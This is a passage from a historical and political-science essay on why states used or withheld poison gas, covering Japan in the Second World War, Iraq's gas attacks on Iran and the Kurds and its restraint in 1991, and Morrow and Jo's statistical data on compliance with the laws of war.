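When Japan went to war with the western powers, its army ordered field commanders not to use gas against them. The fullest account is in the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ, AFPAC, 1946), which American gas officers in occupied Tokyo compiled from interrogations and the few surviving records. Most of the Japanese officers questioned said that changing this policy would have required the emperor's personal decision, because the western powers could retaliate against the Japanese homeland. In China, they said, the chief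 of the army general staff could authorise the use of gas himself.

The witnesses may have exaggerated this difference to protect Hirohito. Bix describes him approving the use of gas in China, and Japanese historians generally think that directives like the one of May 1939 went out with his knowledge. But the army had separate policies for China and for the western powers, whoever approved them.

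There were a few exceptions. Doglia reports that Japanese troops used tear gas on British soldiers in February 1942. On Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, they used toxic smoke on American soldiers twice in January 1943. Grunden thinks a few desperate men were probably responsible. The United States did not retaliate, and the Japanese army was also prepared to overlook small-scale use of gas by the Allies. Morrow expects little doubt about who ordered a gas attack, but here both sides had reason to allow for doubt, since neither wanted a minor incident to start a gas war.

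### Did Japan want to use gas in the Pacific?

Japan's restraint against American forces is evidence that it feared retaliation only if it expected to gain something from using gas against them. Grunden notes that Japanese forces in China usually used gas when attacking across open country, whereas in the Pacific they were often defending small islands at close quarters, where gas was less practical. American soldiers also had better protection against gas than Chinese soldiers did.

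Tojo Hideki, prime minister and war minister for most of the Pacific war, said that the general staff had asked to use gas as the Americans closed in, especially during the fighting for the Mariana Islands in 1944. He refused. He told his interrogators that gas was against international law, that Japan could never match American production, and that its crowded cities were exposed to retaliation from the air.

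Tojo's appeal to law is hard to believe, since Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol and he admitted approving the use of irritants in China. His other two reasons are more convincing. He was answering American officers a few weeks before his trial, and Grunden thinks he was lying when he denied that Japan had used lethal gas in China. That denial could have helped his defence, but he had less to gain by admitting that he feared American gas.

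Evidence other than the interrogations supports this. According to an undated British intelligence assessment reproduced by History Commons, Japanese commanders had orders not to start using gas on their own initiative. They needed special permission even to use certain smoke bombs, in case Anglo-American forces mistook the smoke for gas. The assessment attributes this caution mainly to the Allies' superior equipment and their ability to attack poorly protected Japanese civilians. The US State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* (1944) records a message that Japan sent Washington through the pope's representative in February 1944, promising not to use gas if the United States did not.

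Fear of retaliation explains both why Tojo overruled officers who wanted to use gas in the Pacific and the reasons he gave for refusing. Masks and terrain probably made gas less attractive there, but they do not explain why he had to overrule those officers. Respect for western soldiers is a weak explanation, because Japan treated its Allied prisoners brutally.

### Roosevelt's threat on China's behalf

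Roosevelt tried to extend the same protection to China in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*. He said that the United States would regard gas attacks on China, or on any other ally, as attacks on itself. If Japan continued, he warned, "retaliation in kind and in full measure will be meted out". In the worked example's terms, he was trying to raise *p*, the chance of a reply in kind.

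According to Grunden, Japan's use of vomiting and blister agents in China increased from 1942 through 1943. In December 1943 Chinese officers in Hunan showed British, American and Russian observers captured canisters and shells as proof that the Japanese had used gas in recent fighting there. A newspaper report in Papers Past says that one gas had disabled soldiers for an hour or more but mentions no deaths.

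The threat was weak partly because the United States did not have enough gas in the Pacific in 1942 to retaliate on a large scale. The Allies also showed little interest in the Chinese evidence. In July 1942, a month after Roosevelt's statement, China's ambassador in London, Wellington Koo, submitted detailed papers on Japanese gas attacks to the Allies' Pacific War Council. Wakabayashi reports that Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand all ignored his appeal.

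Carrying out the threat would also have endangered other allies, because gas warfare in the Pacific could have spread to Europe, where Germany might have used gas against an Allied landing. Roosevelt and his military chiefs gave this as a reason for rejecting an American proposal in 1943 to use gas against Japanese island garrisons. Moon (1996, *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*) finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with the declared policy, and that the policy mainly reflected the alliance behind it. An ally that keeps a promise to treat an attack on a weaker country as an attack on itself would have to endure the gas war that followed.

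Roosevelt's warnings seem to have protected Americans more effectively than they protected the Chinese. Tojo said the president's statement strengthened his existing view that gas would be disastrous for Japan. Akiyama Kinsei, a former head of the army's gas warfare school, thought the threat had probably prevented gas attacks across the Pacific. Neither man suggested that the warnings made the army stop using gas in China.

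### The withdrawal of 1944

On 15 July 1944, two years after Roosevelt's first threat, the Japanese army general staff prohibited all chemical shells and withdrew its stocks from the front. Japan stopped producing poison gas at about the same time.

Doglia attributes the order to Roosevelt's warnings. The American gas officers in Tokyo attribute it more specifically to Japanese leaders' fear, after the Allied landings in Normandy, that Germany would use gas in desperation and that the Allies would retaliate against Japan as well. The leaders also worried that an isolated Japanese unit might use gas without permission and provoke full-scale retaliation.

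By then retaliation was a much more serious danger than in 1942. American forces had just taken Saipan, in the Marianas, which brought Japan's main cities within range of their bombers. Japan had issued almost ten million civilian gas masks in its large cities but had built only four public gas shelters. The Japanese were now vulnerable in much the same way as the Chinese, and, as the American officers reconstructed it, Japan's leaders concluded that starting gas warfare would be disastrous.

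It is less certain that the people of China benefited. Grunden suggests that Roosevelt's declaration may have reduced gas use there. But Hata and Tojo said that the policy of using irritants in China remained in force until at least late 1944, and Chinese documents record alleged gas attacks as late as 8 May 1945. Without reliable yearly figures, it is difficult to tell how much the attacks declined after July 1944, or whether they declined because Japan was running out of gas at the front.

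An ally's threat therefore did not protect China in 1942 or 1943, when Japan had little reason to believe it. The withdrawal of 1944 suggests that the same threat might have worked better if backed by large stocks of gas nearby and bombers that could reach Japan. Even then, Tokyo seems to have been thinking about a gas war with the United States rather than punishment for its actions in China.

### The missing charges at Tokyo

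After the surrender, the Allies could punish Japanese leaders without risking retaliation. China hoped that the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which opened in Tokyo in May 1946, would deal with both gas and germ warfare.

An American prosecutor, Colonel Thomas Morrow, went to China and collected testimony, medical evidence and Japanese documents about gas. Meanwhile, John Beebe, an officer of the US Chemical Warfare Service, was questioning Tojo and other leaders to learn about Japan's weapons. When Beebe asked Tojo how he reconciled using irritants with international law, Tojo replied that police forces everywhere used tear gas, and added, "How about the atom bomb?"

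Guillemin finds that the prosecution dropped the Chinese charges under the influence of a few key figures in American military intelligence. The prosecution removed nearly all of Morrow's evidence on gas between two drafts of its brief in May 1946. According to Wakabayashi, Morrow still raised the subject in court for two days that August, but was then suddenly sent home without explanation. Guillemin adds that the growing rivalry with the Soviet Union made Americans less willing to prosecute their new Japanese ally, and that the prosecutors preferred better-documented crimes such as the massacre at Nanjing.

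Another obstacle to germ warfare charges was the immunity American officials gave the leaders of Unit 731 in exchange for their research. The historian Yuki Tanaka suggested that Washington's interest in this research also explained its silence about gas, according to the Associated Press' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*. The immunity deal makes this plausible, but Tanaka was speculating, and the Americans had other reasons to avoid the subject, as they did not want to restrict their own chemical weapons programme or invite questions about Hiroshima.

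Roosevelt had threatened Japan with "complete retribution" if it continued to use gas. In November 1948 the Tokyo tribunal sentenced Tojo to death for other crimes and convicted nobody of using gas or germ weapons against China.

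## Iraqi gas against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88, and Iraqi restraint in 1991

Iran had almost no protection against gas when its war with Iraq began. Over the next eight years it acquired masks and medical treatment, and near the end it produced some gas of its own. The war is therefore a better case than Ethiopia or China for studying how an attacker behaves as the victim's ability to protect itself and retaliate changes. Less than three years after the ceasefire, the same Iraqi government fought a much stronger enemy and did not use gas.

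Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, invaded Iran in September 1980, expecting to win in five days. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered nearly all its territory, rejected a ceasefire and decided to fight on until Saddam's government fell. Iran had more soldiers than Iraq and attacked with massed infantry. Iraq used gas to stop these attacks.

### From mustard gas to nerve agents

Iranian officials dated the first Iraqi chemical attack to January 1981. *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* (Zanders, The Trench, 2001) dates one of the first independent reports to August 1982, when *Newsweek* described a tear gas attack. According to Porter (2014), in *When the Ayatollah Said No to Nukes*, Iranian doctors first recorded mustard gas injuries in mid-1983. Iran complained to the United Nations in November 1983. During an Iranian offensive in February and March 1984, Iraq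 also used tabun, a nerve agent. UN specialists who visited Iran in March confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun.

Morrow's model predicts that a side which gains from gas will use it from the start. Iraq waited almost three years to use lethal gas on any scale, but a shortage of gas may explain the delay. The Wilson Center's *Part II*, an article drawing on captured Iraqi records, explains that Iraq's chemical programme dated from the early 1970s but expanded greatly only during the war. Until 1984 Iraq could easily buy what it needed abroad.

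At first, O'Brien reports, every gas attack needed Saddam's permission, and he sometimes had to visit the front to confirm the order in person. In February 1984 his government alluded to the weapons publicly, announcing that there was an insecticide for "every harmful insect" and that Iraq had it.

Iraq's heaviest gas attacks came when it was in most danger or trying to win back lost ground. In early 1986 Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, at the head of the Persian Gulf, and threatened the city of Basra. The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War* (2018) attributes 8,500 casualties to gas attacks on six days that January and February, although only 35 of the victims died.

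By 1988 Iraq was using gas in its own offensives, with infantry in protective suits advancing after the gas attacks. In *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, Asadzade (2024) describes how Iraq retook al-Faw in 36 hours and within four months had recovered everything it had lost since 1983. Asadzade thinks gas was arguably decisive, contrary to the usual view that it rarely changes the outcome of a war. But by then Iraq's army also vastly outnumbered the Iranian forces facing it, so it is hard to measure how much gas contributed.

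Nobody has a reliable count of the Iranian victims. The highest official American estimate comes from a 1991 CIA report, cited in the online encyclopedia article *Iraqi chemical attacks against Iran*.

| Source | Estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dupuy Institute | 25,600 casualties | To April 1988 |
| Dupuy Institute | Perhaps 45,000 casualties | To the ceasefire in August 1988 |
| CIA, 1991 | More than 50,000 casualties | Whole war |
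| Wilson Center | About 100,000 people exposed | Whole war |
| Porter | 20,000 killed and 100,000 severely injured | Soldiers and civilians |

The number of deaths is even less certain. The Dupuy Institute gives 260 deaths among the 25,600 casualties but suspects a misprint for 2,600. The lower figure implies a death rate of about 1 per cent, which is closer to the 0.4 per cent of early 1986, but the nerve agents Iraq used later were deadlier. Porter's 20,000 deaths would be about 17 per cent of all victims. Even so, gas accounted for a small share of Iran's battle casualties. In one battle in December 1986, it killed five of the 10,000 Iranians killed or injured.

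### Better masks and new targets

Iran's early attempts to protect its soldiers went badly. In April 1984 it ordered 5,000 respirators from an East German company for $12 each and received half-masks made for paint sprayers. Some South Korean masks fitted loosely and lasted only 15 minutes at the front. UN specialists watched Revolutionary Guards, members of Iran's ideological army, handle unexploded chemical bombs in household rubber gloves. On later visits, in 1986 and 1987, the specialists found better protection and high-quality medical care. But The Trench reports that Iranian troops remained poorly protected throughout the war.

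Asadzade finds that from 1987, as Iranian soldiers became better protected, Iraq targeted civilians more. On 28 June 1987 Iraqi aircraft bombed Sardasht, an Iranian town of about 12,000 people, with mustard gas. Some 8,000 people were injured or exposed. Asadzade puts the deaths at 130, while Porter says hundreds died. Iraq later made about 30 chemical attacks on civilian centres.

This shift suggests that Iraq was taking advantage of the protection gap, since townspeople were even less likely than soldiers to have masks. But Iraq also wanted to frighten Iran's leaders into ending the war. It kept gassing soldiers even after their masks improved, and used more gas, and deadlier kinds, in the last year of the war than at any earlier time. If the military-utility account is right, gas attacks should decline against a protected enemy, but Iranian protection was probably still too patchy to test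 this.

### Halabja and the Anfal campaign

The Kurds of northern Iraq had no gas to retaliate with. Their fighters, the peshmerga, had long been in revolt, and by 1987 some were fighting alongside Iranian troops. Brill's *A New Release from the Saddam Files*, an introduction to captured Iraqi records, reports that Saddam told his commanders that his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid had full authority in the north and no longer needed to consult Baghdad constantly. Al-Majid boasted that he would kill the Kurds with chemical weapons. His Anfal campaign of 1988 aimed to crush the revolt by emptying the areas that supported it.

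In mid-March 1988, Iraqi aircraft dropped gas on Halabja, a Kurdish town near the Iranian border. Asadzade estimates that about 5,000 people died. The Trench gives an Iranian figure of more than 5,500 and a Kurdish count of at least 3,200. Doctors from Médecins sans Frontières, who arrived about a week later, reported that the dead seemed to have been caught by surprise while driving, eating or collecting water. Witnesses had seen Iranian soldiers in the town wearing masks and protective clothing, but the residents had neither.

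Saddam may not have ordered the attack. John Nixon, a CIA officer who questioned him after his capture, suggested that al-Majid may have acted on his own initiative. O'Brien reports Nixon's account that Saddam was furious, but only about the damage to Iraq's reputation. Saddam had an obvious motive for telling his captors this, but the account is plausible if al-Majid really had the authority that Saddam described on tape.

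In its 1987 plans for chemical attacks on remote mountain bases, Iraqi military intelligence discussed the diplomatic risk of using gas near the Turkish border. The Kurds could not punish Iraq themselves, but Turkey might have done so if gas or refugees had crossed the border.

Iraq continued its gas attacks after Iran stopped fighting. The US Senate's Riegle Report of 1994, quoted on the website 911plus, describes an air attack on the village of Birjinni on 25 August 1988, five days after the ceasefire. Two human rights organisations later found residues of mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin there. Iraq no longer faced an Iranian offensive, so the emergency that had led it to use gas in 1983 cannot explain this attack.

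### Why Iran did not answer on the same scale

Once Iraq had broken the Geneva Protocol, Iran was legally free to retaliate in kind, and its leaders repeatedly threatened to. In March 1985 Ali Khamenei, then president, promised to "give a firmer reply" if Iraq used gas again (Eisenstadt 2014, *What Iran's Chemical Past Tells Us About Its Nuclear Future*). In August 1986 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, said Iran could now retaliate at Iraq's level.

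This was probably a bluff. The Wilson Center's *Part III*, which examines captured Iraqi files on Iran's chemical programme, cites a December 1986 intelligence assessment that Iran could make only small amounts of mustard gas. Answering US government questions in 2004, Iran said it had produced 24 tonnes of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988 but had never put them into weapons. Apparently Iranian shells and bombs filled with mustard gas, found in Libya in 2011 and 2012, cast doubt on that denial.

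Iran's inability to retaliate in kind therefore explains its restraint for most of the war, but not necessarily in the last year. Iranian officials usually attribute that year's restraint to religion. Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister responsible for the Revolutionary Guard, told Porter that he twice asked Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, for permission to develop chemical weapons. In 1984 Khomeini told him to make masks and antidotes instead. After the bombing of Sardasht, Rafighdoost's ministry began producing mustard agents without Khomeini's knowledge. When Rafighdoost told him, probably in December 1987, Khomeini called such weapons forbidden and asked, "what is the difference between me and Saddam?"

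This story warrants caution. Rafighdoost told it in 2014, when Iran was citing a similar religious ruling in negotiations over its nuclear programme, and nobody has published the text of Khomeini's ruling. A 1985 book from the Iranian army's ideological directorate instead allowed Muslims to make chemical weapons for deterrence and required them to use the weapons if the enemy did. Khomeini had also dropped his religious objections to attacking Iraqi cities, on condition that Iranian radio warned the residents first.

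Iran may also have held back from using gas because it feared Iraqi retaliation. According to Khomeini's biographer Baqer Moin, whom Eisenstadt cites, the Revolutionary Guard asked to use gas as the front collapsed in May and June 1988. Rafsanjani persuaded Khomeini that Iraq would respond by firing more missiles at Tehran, possibly with chemical warheads. About a quarter of the city's people had already fled missile attacks that spring. Two Iranian diplomats, Mohammad Javad Zarif and Mohammad Reza Alborzi, wrote in 1999 that religious leaders found it hard to condone gas, and that Iran's primitive programme was in any case no match for Iraq's. Iran's leaders may have found a religious prohibition easier to accept because breaking it would have been so dangerous.

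Iran may have retaliated on a small scale. Iraqi intelligence recorded six Iranian attacks with mustard gas between April 1987 and May 1988, one with phosgene and one with an unidentified gas. In April 1987 Iraq complained to the UN that phosgene had killed nine of its soldiers and injured 376, which Iran denied. UN specialists examined Iraqi soldiers with mustard gas injuries but could not determine whose gas had caused them, because Iraqi gas often drifted back over Iraqi lines.

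Eisenstadt thinks the files deserve attention because they were secret and meant only for Iraqi forces. One file contains a laboratory analysis of a captured mortar shell whose contents differed from Iraq's own mustard gas. Zanders replies on The Trench that Iraqi officers may have blamed Iran for their own accidents, and that a few munitions "do not make a warfare capacity". Horschig and Tezcür find no conclusive evidence that Iran used chemical weapons systematically. A dataset that counts any use at all could still reasonably list Iran as a user in 1987.

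If Iran had no usable gas before 1987, Iraq's conduct up to then fits the reciprocity account well. The final year fits less well, because Iraq should have become more cautious once Iran had gas, but instead it used much more of its own. Iraqi officers took the danger seriously, and one assessment warned that Iran was likely to attack Iraqi cities, "especially Baghdad". In 1985 the army had gassed one of its own regiments in an exercise to reduce its soldiers' fear of gas. The account can explain the escalation only by the small size of Iran's arsenal. In the worked example's terms, *p*, the chance of a reply, had risen, but *c*, the damage each reply would do, was still low.

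If Khomeini's religious ruling was decisive, Iran is a rare example of a state that suffered years of gas attacks and still refused on moral grounds to retaliate in kind. This would support the norm account, though restraint did nothing to protect Iran. If Rafsanjani's warning was decisive, fear of retaliation helped the attacker, because Iraq's greater power to retaliate kept Iran from replying in kind after Iraq had broken the ban.

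### What the United Nations and the United States did

UN teams investigated the use of gas in 1984, 1986 and 1987, and three times in 1988. They repeatedly confirmed that chemical weapons had injured Iranians, but no Security Council resolution named Iraq as the violator.

| Date | Iraqi use of gas | Outside response |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Mustard gas against Iranian troops | Iran complains to the UN in November |
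| February–March 1984 | Mustard gas and tabun against an offensive | UN team confirms both; Washington condemns Iraq and tightens export rules |
| January–March 1986 | Heavy attacks around al-Faw | Resolution 582 in February; a Council statement names Iraq in March |
| June 1987 | Sardasht | Resolution 598 in July calls for a ceasefire |
| March 1988 | Halabja | Resolution 612 in May |
| April–August 1988 | Offensives against Iran and attacks on Kurds | UN teams report growing use; Resolution 620 in late August |

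Security Council resolutions 582, 612 and 620 called on both sides to respect the Geneva Protocol, which Horschig and Tezcür criticise as a false moral equivalence. The Council's statement of March 1986 more directly expressed concern that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons on many occasions, but a statement has less legal weight than a resolution.

The United States sought to prevent an Iranian victory. The National Security Archive describes an official review of a shift in policy towards Iraq after President Reagan signed a directive on the region in July 1983. By then, Iran had been reporting gas attacks for some time. The United States later gave Iraq images and maps of Iranian positions, which Asadzade considers instrumental in Iraq's chemical attacks of 1988. A week after Halabja, a State Department spokesman said that Iraq appeared to have used gas there but that Iran might have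 done so too. Yet the captured Iraqi files that the Wilson Center examined contain no attempt to blame Iran for Halabja, although Iraq had strong reason to do so.

The export controls of 1984 unintentionally hindered Iran more than Iraq, which had already bought most of what it needed. Iran had to buy chemicals through front companies. Small states had warned at Geneva in 1925 that an export ban would favour countries that could already make gas.

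Iran's isolation contributed to the weak response. Its government had held American diplomats hostage and was trying to spread its revolution to neighbouring countries, and western governments wanted Iraq as a counterweight. They might have kept quiet for that reason whoever the victims were. The response to Halabja is better evidence for the conditional norm, since the Kurds had taken no hostages. But a strong reaction would also have hurt Iraq while it was still fighting Iran.

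### Whether the silence encouraged Iraq

Iraq used more gas after each mild international response, but also whenever it needed to stop an Iranian offensive or mount its own. The dates alone cannot show whether the mild responses encouraged Saddam or he would have escalated anyway.

The change in Saddam's control over gas is better evidence. O'Brien reports that he let his commanders decide when and where to use it once he was confident that no strong outside reaction would follow. His earlier, tighter control must have slowed the army down, and he presumably accepted this because he feared the political consequences of an unauthorised attack.

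A recording of Saddam's advisers discussing the UN ceasefire resolution in July 1987 also suggests that they were not very worried. "We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us," one said, adding that there was "no problem there". Saddam's deputy, Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, proposed offering witnesses to Iranian gas attacks. Both men treated the use of gas as an argument to win at the UN and showed no sign of expecting punishment.

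The captured records described by Brill and the Wilson Center contain no statement by Saddam that he launched a particular attack because outsiders had stayed silent. Their silence more likely removed a restraint than gave him a motive. Iraq already had strong military reasons to use gas, and its leaders learned from the weak response that the penalty, *a*, would be small.

Gas also helped Iraq end the war. When Khomeini accepted the ceasefire in July 1988, his reasons included Iraq's chemical weapons and Iran's inability to neutralise them. Rafsanjani recalled that after Halabja even the Revolutionary Guard's leaders showed fear that Iraq could do the same to the Iranian city of Tabriz. Saddam therefore had reason to conclude that breaking the ban had benefited Iraq.

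### Iraqi restraint in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out in January and February 1991. Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them against coalition troops. According to Golov's *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013), it fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads.

Many American officials credited their own threats for Iraq's restraint. In Geneva in January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker warned the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons the American people would demand vengeance, "and we have the means to exact it". He added that the United States would also aim to remove the Iraqi government. Israel's science minister had threatened in July 1990 to retaliate in kind if Iraq attacked with gas. An analysis from the Federation of American Scientists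 concludes that such threats explain why the missiles carried no gas, since Iraq had chemical warheads for them.

The participants' recollections conflict. Isegoria's blog post *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes Baker as saying that Saddam recalled the warning when interrogators asked why he had not used gas, and Aziz as saying that using it against "such an enemy" would have been unwise. But *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) reports that Saddam told his interrogators he had not known that Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. Aziz had refused to deliver a letter from President Bush containing a similar warning. The letter also threatened Iraq with terrible consequences for destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and Saddam burned them anyway.

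Iraq thought a nuclear attack was possible and rehearsed evacuations of Baghdad. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the researcher David Palkki argues that Saddam believed the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not Iraq used gas. If so, the threat of a nuclear strike gave him little reason to withhold gas. The book chapter *Iraq versus the United States* instead interprets the preparations as a precaution in case Iraqi leaders misjudged what would provoke a nuclear strike. If that is right, they believed there was a threshold for a strike, and avoiding gas would have been a way to stay below it.

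Palkki makes a similar objection to the idea that Saddam held back because he feared for his government. Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him, so Baker was threatening something he already expected. But an army marching on Baghdad would have been more dangerous to him than an American wish to remove him, and he seems to have held his gas in reserve to prevent such an advance. In a recorded meeting in mid-January 1991 he ordered chemical and germ weapons made ready for use against Saudi and Israeli cities, but "only in the case we are obliged". He also arranged for someone else to give the order if he could not. After his capture he said that Iraq had not used these weapons because the war had not threatened its sovereignty. Golov likewise finds that American and Israeli threats played only a minor part in his restraint, and that his own conditions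 for using the weapons were never met.

If Buch, Sagan and Golov are right, each side's restraint depended partly on the other's, and Iraq would hold back its worst weapons as long as the coalition stopped short of Baghdad, not in return for the coalition forgoing gas. The captured records leave room for doubt, because Saddam told his staff not to document such programmes and later set up a committee to erase the evidence.

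Wartime reports describe less restraint on the battlefield. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) cites a British signals officer who heard Iraqi commanders receive permission to use gas if coalition troops crossed the border. If this is true, Saddam was willing to use gas in the ground war, and something other than restraint prevented it. The coalition's advance took only about four days and followed weeks of bombing, so Iraqi units may have had no chance to use gas. Coalition soldiers also had masks and protective suits and moved quickly, which would have made it less effective. These explanations do not account for the absence of gas in the missile attacks on Israel. Iraq had weeks to prepare those attacks, the target was a civilian population, and the minister in charge of the chemical weapons had told Saddam that the weapons were ready.

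The United States did not use chemical weapons either, although it still had large stocks. Baker wrote in his memoirs that Bush had decided in December 1990 not to answer an Iraqi gas attack with chemical or nuclear weapons. Baker's hint at a nuclear reply was therefore a bluff, and Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later called it bad practice to threaten what one does not intend to do. The coalition could defeat Iraq without gas, so it lost little militarily by giving up retaliation in kind. To the extent that American threats restrained Saddam, they did so because he feared punishment by means other than gas.

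In March 1991, soon after the war ended, Iraq again used gas against its own people. Rebels had risen against Saddam in the south, and Iraqi helicopters attacked them with sarin, according to the Arms Control Association. When the first attacks failed, the helicopters dropped up to 200 tear gas bombs near Karbala and Najaf. A US Department of Defense inquiry cites intelligence that Iraqi leaders also considered chemical attacks on the town of Al Hillah.

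The rebels had no protection and could not retaliate in kind, whereas the coalition could have punished Iraq severely. This fits the reciprocity account. But Saddam told his interrogators that he had kept his gas for threats to his rule, and that explanation also fits, because the rebels were trying to overthrow him and the coalition had stopped short of Baghdad.

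## What the statistics show about unequal power

Italy, Japan and Iraq used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with it, and held back against enemies who could. But three attackers are too few to establish a rule. James Morrow models restraint as a bargain enforced by retaliation. He and Hyeran Jo, his main assistant on the project, collected data on many more wars, including those in which nobody broke the ban.

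### How Morrow and Jo scored the wars

Morrow and Jo describe their method in the IILJ draft of 2009. They took every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and split each one into pairs of enemies. With 11 Allied states and four Central Powers, the First World War has 44 possible pairs. They dropped pairs that never fought, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and merged states that fought under one command. Each remaining pair counts as two cases, one for each side's conduct towards the other.

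They scored each case in nine areas of the laws of war: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, declarations of war and the wounded. They rated the seriousness and frequency of violations from 1 to 4, using mainly the work of historians, and multiplied the two ratings. Morrow then grouped the results into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance. He left declarations of war out of the main analysis because an enemy cannot reciprocate them. Of 947 cases in the other eight areas, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance.

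Morrow and Jo gave a state a score of full compliance on chemical and biological weapons if the specialist histories mentioned no use of them. They assumed that any state could have made such weapons, even if it had none. The data therefore do not distinguish a state that had gas and held back from a state that had no gas to use. For aerial bombing, by contrast, they gave no score to a state without an air force. The data also do not record whether a victim could retaliate in kind.

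### A good record with lopsided exceptions

Chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record of the eight areas, and the treatment of civilians has the worst. Morrow attributes the ranking to how easily individual soldiers can break each rule without orders, as he had in an earlier journal article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). The scoring rule must also have raised the score for chemical and biological weapons, since many of the states that kept the ban on gas had no gas to use.

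The results change if we count only wars in which at least one side broke the rules. The last column of the table below gives the average difference between the two sides' conduct, in steps on the four-level scale.

| Area | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides did | Average gap where at least one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 | 1.04 |
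| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 | 0.95 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 | 0.70 |
| Prisoners | 85 | 79 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 | 0.48 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 | 0.38 |

Violations were rarest for chemical and biological weapons, but when they happened, the two sides' conduct differed more than in any other area. Morrow writes that the use of chemical weapons "tends to be one-sided".

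The data probably understate this. Morrow lists the pairs in which one side complied fully while the other committed frequent major violations, and the only chemical entry is Germany against Belgium in the First World War. Italy's gas attacks on Ethiopia are missing, apparently because the coders counted Ethiopia's dum-dum bullets as a violation in the same category. Japan's gas war in China is also missing, which implies that the coders recorded some Chinese violation, although the draft notes that China had no chemical weapons to match Japan's. They also scored Iran as a user of chemical weapons from 1987. As a result, three of the most unequal gas wars of the century appear in the data as wars in which both sides broke the rules.

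### What joint ratification adds

Morrow's main finding is that when one side's conduct deteriorates, the other side's worsens more if both have ratified the relevant treaty. This response was 28 to 162 per cent stronger, depending on the comparison. The 162 per cent figure compares democracies in jointly ratified wars with democracies whose enemy had not ratified. The 28 per cent figure compares joint ratification with no ratification on either side, though a note in the draft gives 26 per cent.

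These percentages come from the draft, but the finding also appears in the 2014 book. According to Chilton, Morrow concludes that joint ratification makes restraint more likely and, when restraint fails, makes violations by both sides more likely. Chilton also complains that even readers trained in statistics will struggle to follow exactly how Morrow tested each hypothesis.

The treaty effect is hard to see in the raw figures. States complied fully in 42 per cent of cases with joint ratification and 39 per cent of the others. The effect is clearer in the four areas, including gas, where individual soldiers have the least scope to break the rules. In those areas, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs when both had ratified, compared with 37 per cent when neither had. This difference does not prove that the treaties caused the restraint, because governments that intend to keep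 a rule are more likely to ratify it.

A stronger response is also of no use to a victim that has nothing to respond with. Ethiopia and Iran both had the benefit of joint ratification, and both suffered gas attacks. One might hope that such victims could make the attacker pay in some other area of the laws of war, but Morrow found little sign of this. He checked whether unusually bad conduct by one side in one area went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy in another. Only five of 28 such links reached even a loose standard of statistical significance, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the wrong direction. (The test would not detect a lawful response, such as heavier bombing of military targets.)

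### Why power seems to matter so little

Morrow had no firm prediction about relative power because he thought it could work either way. A strong state has less to fear from retaliation, but it can also expect to win without breaking the rules. In the IILJ draft's results, stronger states committed somewhat more violations when they had not ratified the relevant treaty. Joint ratification removed nearly all the difference. Among states that lost their wars, the weaker ones complied less. Morrow concludes that relative power has "no substantial effect on compliance".

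This finding can be consistent with the one-sided record of gas, because Morrow estimated the effect of power across all eight areas together. His graphs illustrate that effect with the treatment of the wounded. Almost any army, however weak, can kill wounded enemies or prisoners, but a country without a chemical industry cannot retaliate with gas. Inequality could therefore matter a great deal for gas and hardly at all for the wounded.

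Pooling all areas can hide such an effect. Chemical and biological weapons account for 102 of the 533 pairs in the table, or 19 per cent. Suppose that being much stronger raised the chance of a violation by 10 percentage points for these weapons and had no effect elsewhere. The average effect across all areas would be about 2 points, which is easy to overlook.

The measure of power is also a poor substitute for the ability to retaliate. Morrow compares sides that are moderately stronger or weaker than average, whereas Italy's advantage over Ethiopia was enormous. A state's general strength is a poor guide to how much gas it has, since a small industrial state could have plenty and a large agricultural one none.

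Morrow (2014), in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, lists seven questions to answer with statistics, and none of them concerns relative power. The book gives no reason to put more weight on the low overall effect of relative power, so that result is weak evidence against the reciprocity account of gas.

Another part of the draft comes closer to testing inequality. Morrow looked for states that, contrary to his statistical predictions, committed frequent major violations early in a war. He found 17 cases, including Japan's use of gas in China, and judged that in 11 of them the violator would have gained even if the victim had retaliated. This fits his theory, but he made the judgement knowing that a violation had occurred. He did not judge the wars in which both sides kept the rules this way, and some of those may have been just as unequal.

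### The dispute over norms

In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar used the same data in the journal *Nonproliferation Review* to ask whether deterrence or norms better explained the decline of gas use in wars between states. They concluded that norms did, and described the data as containing 222 cases of chemical weapons use.

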